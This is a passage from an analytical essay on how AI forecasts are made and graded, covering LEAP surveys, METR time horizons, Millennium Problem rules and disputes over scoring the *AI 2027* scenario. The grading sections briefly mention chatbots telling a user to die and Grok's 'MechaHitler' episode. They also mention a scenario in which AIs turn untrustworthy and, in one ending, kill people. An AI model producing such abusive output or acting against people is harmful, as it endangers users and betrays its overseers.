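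LEAP also asked about METR's time horizons, and the forecast was soon out of date. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. Experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling time of about seven months, METR's older figure. Eighteen days after the survey opened, METR published a measurement of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

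The median expert expected an eight-hour horizon by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the public by 2037. Eight hours is 1.4 doublings beyond the Mythos result, so even at seven months per doubling, AI would reach it by early 2027. Mythos may have been unusually good for its date, but progress would still have to slow sharply for the experts' median to be right. It may also be impossible to tell who was right, because a model that reached the target would probably have a 50% horizon of 32 to 48 hours, well beyond METR's 16-hour limit.

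### When the rules matter more than the AI

In August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Clay Institute's million-dollar mathematics problems. The experts' median forecasts were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. About a year later, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Alpöge and a colleague announced a stronger solution on 20 November, the same day as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is also on Clay's list.

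This looks like a large underestimate, but the forecasts for 2027 will probably score well because the question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute says so. The institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Even if the wait began in September 2026, it can't end before September 2028. For the Riemann proof it may not have begun, because Alpöge released computer code instead of a conventional paper.

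Some forecasters had noticed this. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he gave 2027 a 2% chance because of the two-year rule, and 2030 a 40% chance, about twice the panel's figure. Other panelists may have read the rules as carefully and worried that Clay would be slow, since it took seven years over the only prize it has awarded. The panel's 20% for 2030 therefore combines doubts about AI with doubts about Clay's procedures, and nobody can separate the two.

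Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) shows the same difficulty with fewer forecasters. The median forecast from its 17 participants was December 2035, but the question requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. The Riemann result probably wouldn't qualify, because Alpöge guided the AI for months.

Another LEAP question had a more basic flaw. It asked what percentage of panelists would describe AI progress by 2030 as slow, moderate or rapid, and the institute reported the answers as the probability of each outcome. A panelist who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, should answer 20% for "rapid". That answer would look like a 20% chance of rapid progress, which the panelist considers impossible. According to *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*,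 the LEAP team corrected its wording but maintained that the main findings stood.

### Sixty years of dates

In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in 1985 they were still far from that.

In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third of the predictions put its arrival 16 to 25 years after they were made. Experts' dates looked much like those of amateurs, and like those of earlier predictions that had already failed.

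LEAP's date of 2050 is 24 years after its survey. In 2023, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines better than humans at every task, which was also 24 years away. Either date could still be right, but the matching gaps are a reason to ask whether respondents relied on evidence or chose a date about two decades away because it felt safe.

Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, suggest that forecasts of this kind did badly because their target was so vague. They contrast these forecasts with a chart in the 1995 edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, which showed the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965. When extended, the line reached the human champion's rating in 1997, the year Deep Blue beat Kasparov.

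The research group AI Impacts has asked AI researchers about specific tasks as well as human-level AI. Ten years after its 2016 survey, several of the median dates can be checked:

| Task | Median date given in 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | No robot could by then |
| Write simple Python programs, such as one that sorts a list | 2024 | AI could by about 2021 |
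| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | AI could by about 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates | 2050 | AI could by 2026 at the latest |

The researchers' predicted dates were too early for robots, a few years too late for text and code, and more than two decades too late for mathematics. No single correction, such as moving every date five years earlier, would have fixed all four.

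The group's 2023 survey included tasks closer to what agents do. Respondents gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could, without help, build a payment-processing website from scratch or download a language model and train it further. Coding agents can probably do both already, so these dates look a year or two late.

The same survey's dates for all human work are much less useful. Sarma and colleagues note that between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median for machines beating humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, and the median for automating all labour moved 48 years earlier. Asking about the same milestone in different ways shifts the answer by 10 to 15 years. The two medians are also 69 years apart. The main difference between the questions was that one asked about tasks and the other about occupations. A machine that can do every task can do every occupation, so the answers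 should have been close. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap partly to economic deployment, but the survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, for both questions.

### A date for working agents

None of these samples gives a median date for an agent that can do an ordinary office job. LEAP's definition of AGI requires a system to outperform 90% of professionals at almost everything, while an employer might be satisfied with an agent that does accounts as well as an average clerk. The closest question in the AI Digest survey was about OSWorld scores. Agents beat that forecast by almost 13 points in 2025, but in the same year one agent spent 14 minutes failing to use a drop-down menu. Even a perfect forecast of the score would have been a poor guide to whether people could rely on an agent to run their errands.

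The samples also contain few outcomes. The 421 respondents forecast only five benchmark results, all from the same year, and the tournament adds only four AI results. Adding respondents would do little to show how well forecasters would do in a different kind of year.

Since 2022, panels have underestimated AI progress on tasks with checkable answers more often than they have overestimated it. The main exception is SWE-bench Verified in 2025. LEAP's capability dates are therefore probably too late, and by more for software than for work whose results nobody can check quickly.

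Forecast dates for adoption need a separate correction, but the samples disagree on whether to move them earlier or later. Company revenue grew faster than forecasters expected, while shopping by agents fell short. LEAP's experts expected driverless cars to provide 7.3% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, up from 0.27% at the end of 2024. Mayland assumed that the share would double each year and got 2.2%. He argues that AI's abilities grow quickly but are put to use slowly, because each city has its own regulations. If his estimate is closer, the experts will have overestimated the pace of adoption after underestimating how fast time horizons would grow.

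Some current forecasting questions are better suited to agents. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* covers coding uplift as well as benchmarks and revenue, and those forecasts are due at the end of this month. The State of AI Report predicts that by its 2027 edition, an agent will halve its failure rate on new tasks after a month of customer work, without a new model. That would test whether an agent can learn on the job.

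## Why judges disagree about the same scenario

Reviewers have reached very different verdicts on *AI 2027*. In October 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* found its predictions for the middle of that year "substantially vindicated". Four months later, the *AI 2027* team graded progress at 65% of the predicted pace. Second Thoughts interpreted this grade unfavorably, because the speed-up of software research scored worst and most of the 65% came from measures with little bearing on what AI can do. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites the team's later figure of 70–90% and calls the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts.

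These reviewers mostly agree about what AI can do, but they disagree about what the scenario predicted, which predictions matter and how close a prediction must be to count as correct.

### Vague wording

*AI 2027* predicts that chatbots will cause no further incidents as extreme as Gemini telling a user to die, and at least three different grades for that prediction are defensible. Grok's "MechaHitler" episode is hard to grade because a footnote excludes behaviour that users encouraged, and AI Futures Project judged that users had prompted some of Grok's behaviour but not all of it.

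A grader who thinks any prompting excuses an incident would mark the sentence correct, while one who thinks a well-behaved chatbot should have resisted would mark it wrong. A very literal grader could exclude the incident because it happened in July and the sentence is in the late 2025 chapter, although the footnote refers to all of 2025.

The two-year scorecard for *Situational Awareness* has a good rule for such cases. It grades each claim as a careful reader would have understood it at publication, even if the author could later retreat to a safer reading. Most readers in April 2025 would have taken the sentence about incidents to mean that chatbots would stop embarrassing their makers so badly, so by that rule the prediction was probably a miss.

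Judges can still disagree about how to apply the rule. The scorecard marks Aschenbrenner wrong for expecting open models to fade, since his policy advice depends on secrecy giving America a lasting lead. One reader thought open models were still too far behind for this to be a clear miss, and the scorecard's writer conceded that the margin wasn't huge. A narrower claim, that the very best models would stay proprietary, has held up.

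Sometimes another passage clarifies a vague word. In *AI 2027*, companies "frequently" update their models, and one reader gave this a B− or B because the word suggested daily or weekly retraining. An author replied in the AI Futures Project blog discussion that the story doesn't reach that stage until early 2027.

But two passages can also conflict. The text describes the fictional model Agent-1 as a scatterbrained employee, which fits the coding agents of early 2026. Another reader took one of the project's charts to mean that Agent-1 could do tasks of between a week and a month at 80% reliability, which no public model could do. The reader asked how the predictions about Agent-1 could be mostly correct if nobody had built it yet. The authors had graded the description, and a grader who started from the chart would have given a much lower grade.

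### Changed milestones

In April 2025 Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder was 2030. By early 2026 his date for an Automated Coder was 2032, as he told AXRP. The Automated Coder is an easier milestone than the superhuman coder, so his forecast for the same achievement had moved by more than two years.

The confusion can also make a change look smaller than it was. In November the introduction to an article on 凤凰网 said that the forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher had moved five months earlier. That figure was how far AI's speed-up of research was ahead of *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's forecast for the milestone had moved earlier by about a year or more, from even odds before 2029 to likely in 2027.

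AI Futures Project lists several other errors in the press. Inc magazine ran a headline about an expert who "Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027". In the scenario, superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027, but AI kills people in 2030, and only in one of the two endings. Several newspapers attributed to Kokotajlo a forecast that used Lifland's settings, because the project's website displayed those settings by default.

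Even careful readers can get a forecaster's dates wrong. In a footnote, Sarma and colleagues write that Kokotajlo's forecast moved from about 2027 to about 2030, citing the project's correction. His median was 2027 in January 2025, but it was already 2028 when the scenario came out.

The remedy is to record each forecast with its forecaster, milestone, statistic and date of issue. An entry such as "Lifland, Automated Coder, median, January 2026: early 2032" is awkward but hard to misread. Subtracting one forecast date from another is meaningful only when the forecaster, milestone and statistic all match.

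### Conditions added later

Lifland and colleagues made their August 2026 forecasts conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI down. That is reasonable, since someone who understands AI research may have no idea what Congress will do. But the condition is easy to miss, because their November update is titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All" and the words "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown" come further down.

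Such a condition can also make a forecaster's record look better than it is, even when the graders are honest. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 milestones a 50% chance if nobody slows AI down, and only 30 arrive. If graders count all 30 as hits but excuse half of the 70 misses because of some slowdown, the record becomes 30 out of 65, or 46%, and the forecaster looks well calibrated. The graders could defend each of these decisions, since a milestone that arrives despite a slowdown would presumably have arrived without it.

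Graders can prevent this by defining a slowdown in advance and excusing only the delay it caused. OpenAI's two-week pause in one kind of training could excuse a miss of about two weeks, but not a year. Graders also shouldn't apply the condition to forecasts from before August 2026, because readers of those forecasts had reason to think the authors had already allowed for slowdowns.

### Measures that fail

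AI Digest's survey for 2025 included a question about OpenAI's rating of how dangerously persuasive its models were. That April, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the categories it rates. A grader could cancel the question or answer "no" because OpenAI never announced a higher rating. A respondent who had put the chance of a higher rating at 40% would get a Brier score of 0.16 from a "no", which would improve most forecasters' averages. Cancelling is fairer, because OpenAI's decision gave no evidence of whether the respondent had been right about persuasion.

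Other measures remain in use but stop being informative. Sarma and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a set of exam questions from 2020 on which GPT-3 scored about 43% and human experts about 90%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and many later models have scored in the high 80s. A judge who looked only at MMLU would conclude that AI had barely improved after 2023. Similarly, *AI 2027* implies a time horizon of three working weeks for the end of 2026, which is too long for METR to measure reliably.

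It helps to name a backup measure when making the forecast. For instance, a forecaster could agree that if METR's tasks become too easy, a panel will judge whether an agent has finished three projects that each take a professional three weeks.

A measure can also change when new evidence alters its starting value. *AI 2027* got a pace of only 0.17 for the speed-up of software research because METR's trial of early-2025 coding tools, which came out after the scenario, lowered the authors' starting estimate. Second Thoughts reported this pace as 17% of the predicted uplift. One author told a reader that the grade was "arguably" too harsh.

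The scenario was wrong about how much AI was helping but roughly right, as far as anyone can measure, about how fast that help would grow. Grading the two claims separately removes most of the disagreement, though both matter to a reader who wants to know when agents will be useful.

### Who does the grading

*AI 2027* grades its own predictions. The graders wrote the scenario, so they know what they meant, and they have admitted errors that outsiders might have missed, such as the faulty graph. But they also choose which predictions to include and how to weight them, and the February score ranges from 58% to 84% depending on those choices. Their published spreadsheet partly remedies this by letting readers change the weights.

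The Manifold market on *Will we develop Leopold's 'drop-in remote AI workers' by end of 2027?* defers to Aschenbrenner on the verdict, though one trader remarked that he has "a modest incentive" to say yes. The market's creator could have asked him in advance to clarify the definition and left the verdict to someone else.

AI has also helped grade Aschenbrenner's essay. In an evaluation from March 2026, Claude did the substantive analysis and Gemini criticised it twice, while a person supplied the prompts and worked on the presentation. A scorecard from June carries a warning that more than 30% of its text is probably AI-generated, and its writer also used Claude to gather evidence. The March evaluation described revenue as Aschenbrenner's clearest miss, but the June scorecard listed open models as the clearest miss and left revenue out of its table. The March evaluator later softened the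 wording of the revenue verdict after agreeing with a reader that it was harsh.

The June scorecard also took some of its evidence from the March evaluation. If the two had agreed, that would have been weaker evidence than it seemed, because they shared sources and an AI model.

There is little sign that AI graders favour their makers. Claude gave an F to a prediction about code by Amodei, who heads the company that built it. A more ordinary problem is that nobody can retrace how an AI arrived at an overall score. In March a reader of the project's blog posted an assessment by ChatGPT that put progress at 70% of *AI 2027*'s pace, with a range of 60–80%. The assessment listed sensible evidence on both sides but included no calculation connecting that evidence to the number.

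AI is therefore more useful for finding evidence than for giving the final grade. A person should check a sample of the facts and run the same instructions on a rival company's model to see which verdicts change. Sarma and colleagues did something like the first of these. Three language models drafted most of their report, and human researchers directed the work, checked the facts and revised it. The report recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. The models that drafted it were made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so they wouldn't meet that standard.

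### "It was a scenario, not a prediction"

When a scenario turns out wrong, its writers can reply that they never meant it as a prediction. This is fair if they said so when they published it and don't ask readers to rely on the dates. Citrini's memo has a disclaimer in its preface, so it would be unfair to call the memo a failed forecast just because the S&P 500 doesn't crash in November 2027.

The defence is weaker for *AI 2027*. In their foreword, Kokotajlo and colleagues write, "Our goal is predictive accuracy", and say one reason to make concrete predictions is that readers can "evaluate years later who was right". They did hedge the speed at the time. In Astral Codex Ten's announcement, Alexander asked whether the team really thought things would move this fast, and answered, "Sort of no". But the foreword had no note about the later medians until November 2025.

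In the AXRP interview, Lifland says the team tried to write what it thought most likely on the most important points, including the timeline, whether AI would be misaligned and how far governments would get involved. It then had to fill in details it thought improbable. He recalls giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals the AIs develop in the story. If real AIs develop other goals, it is fair to reply that the team thought this detail improbable. That reply would not work if AI stopped improving in 2026, because the timeline was one of the points on which the team tried to write what it thought most likely.

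Even when the defence is fair, parts of a scenario remain testable. *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds* (Howerton and Lessler, 2025) discusses an airline that projects its earnings for 2% and 5% growth in travel, then sees 3% growth. Comparing either projection with actual earnings mixes the error from assuming the wrong growth rate with any error in the airline's model.

The two errors can cancel, so that a model "gets the right answer, but for the wrong reason". Citrini's predicted stock-market peak may be an example. Share prices reportedly fell because investors doubted AI's profits, not because AI was succeeding too well.

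Howerton and Lessler's best remedies use variation between places. If some American states vaccinate more people than others, researchers can estimate how many people would have gone to hospital at the vaccination rate a scenario assumed, even if no state had exactly that rate. Even without a national crash, somebody could similarly test Citrini's link between white-collar layoffs and spending by comparing cities that lose many white-collar jobs with cities that lose few.

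Another of their methods is to rerun the original model with the conditions that actually occurred. Whoever does this must not use anything learned since, which is hard when a better result would help their reputation. Howerton and Lessler suggest building a simple stand-in for the model in advance, so that anyone can enter the real conditions later.

The order of events is testable too. In *AI 2027*, AI nearly automates coding in early 2027, which leads China to steal the leading company's model. The theft narrows the company's lead, making it harder for the company to slow down when its AI starts to look untrustworthy. If companies automate coding, whether in 2027 or 2029, and China doesn't react, the first of these links is wrong.

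### Hindsight, selection and luck

Once people know what happened, they tend to think it was easier to foresee than it was. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. Todd was more optimistic than most, but gave it only a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. When former Google head Eric Schmidt predicted rapid progress in mathematics, Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Most experts would have agreed with Marcus at the time, though a judge in 2026 could easily mock him for it.

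*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026), a paper on AI systems that make forecasts, includes audit instructions that would help with such disagreements. For each cause the forecaster overlooked, the auditor records whether the forecaster could have found evidence of it at the time. By this test, the wrong starting value for coding uplift in *AI 2027* is fairly forgivable, because METR's trial came later. The badly drawn time-horizon curve is less forgivable, because the authors could have checked it against their own model. The auditor can also answer "hard to judge" when a single outcome isn't enough to show whether a forecaster gave a factor too much weight.

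Every review also grades a forecast against the one history that happened, so the grade depends partly on luck. Aschenbrenner's revenue prediction came within a factor of two because Anthropic grew twelvefold in a year. If Anthropic had grown much more slowly, the largest AI company might have had half as much revenue, though some of Anthropic's customers would have gone to OpenAI instead. The essay would then have received a worse grade for the same reasoning.

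Reviewers also disagree because they review different predictions. Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI over the past 18 months, while most of the high-profile predictions settled by AI Forecast Ledger overestimated it. Both can be right, because Todd looked mainly at surveys, forecasting panels and his own record. He also found company leaders a little too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that whatever they promised within six months took six to 18 months.

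People are more likely to remember scenarios that came true. Kokotajlo's 2021 story is famous partly because so much of it did, and *AI 2027* cites it in the foreword as a reason to take the new scenario seriously. If 20 people had written such stories and each had a 10% chance of looking prescient by luck, there would be an 88% chance that at least one would (1 − 0.9^20). Nobody knows how many comparable stories there were. Kokotajlo's was unusually detailed, which makes luck a weaker explanation, but a fair sample would include every dated scenario from the same year, even the forgotten ones.

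### Scenarios that change events

Some forecasts help to bring about what they describe. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation about how quickly chips were improving. Chipmakers then planned around it, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep to its pace. OpenAI's goal of an automated research intern by September 2026 probably worked a bit like this, since the company could direct staff and chips towards meeting it.

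A warning can also delay the event it predicts. *AI 2027* forecasts a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, but its authors now want a pause. If governments imposed one because of their work, that system would not arrive in 2027, and the missed date would be partly a sign of the authors' success. But anyone whose forecast failed could claim the same. A judge should ask for evidence that the scenario changed a decision, such as a minister's memo or a company's board minutes, and for an estimate of the resulting delay.

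A scenario can influence some of the outcomes it predicts more than others. A popular one could raise the valuations of AI companies or, as Citrini's memo may have done, lower share prices for a week. It can hardly change whether an existing agent passes a test, so graders should keep test scores separate from prices and policies.

### A protocol for a fair review

Suppose someone said in January 2025 that "agents will be fully functional by 2027", and two people now want to grade the claim. They should settle the following before they look at any results:

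| Step | For this claim |
|---|---|
| Record the original words and date | January 2025, with no definition, probability or conditions |
| Choose the reading a careful listener would have taken | Agents on general sale do ordinary remote projects without help by the end of 2026. Report the end of 2027 separately |
| Name a test and a backup | At least half the projects in the Remote Labor Index. If the index closes, three clients judge 50 new freelance projects by the same rule |
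| Decide what would excuse a miss | Nothing, since the speaker set no conditions |
| Choose the graders | One sceptic and one optimist, neither with a stake, who grade separately before comparing. AI may collect evidence, which a person checks |
| Find a rival forecast from the same time | Newman's slow story of January 2025, in which people are still waiting for the year of the agent after 2030 |
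| Vary the doubtful choices | Repeat the grading with thresholds of 40% and 60% |

The best published score is 41.3%, so both graders should record a miss for 2026 unless an agent reaches 50% by the end of that year, and they should leave the reading for 2027 open. They should add that Newman's slow scenario also looks wrong, because agents that complete two-fifths of such projects are well ahead of what it predicts.

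The last row matters most here. The index came out nine months after the speaker made the claim, so the graders, not the speaker, chose the 50% threshold. The claim came true in November if the threshold is 40%, and is further from coming true if it is 60%.
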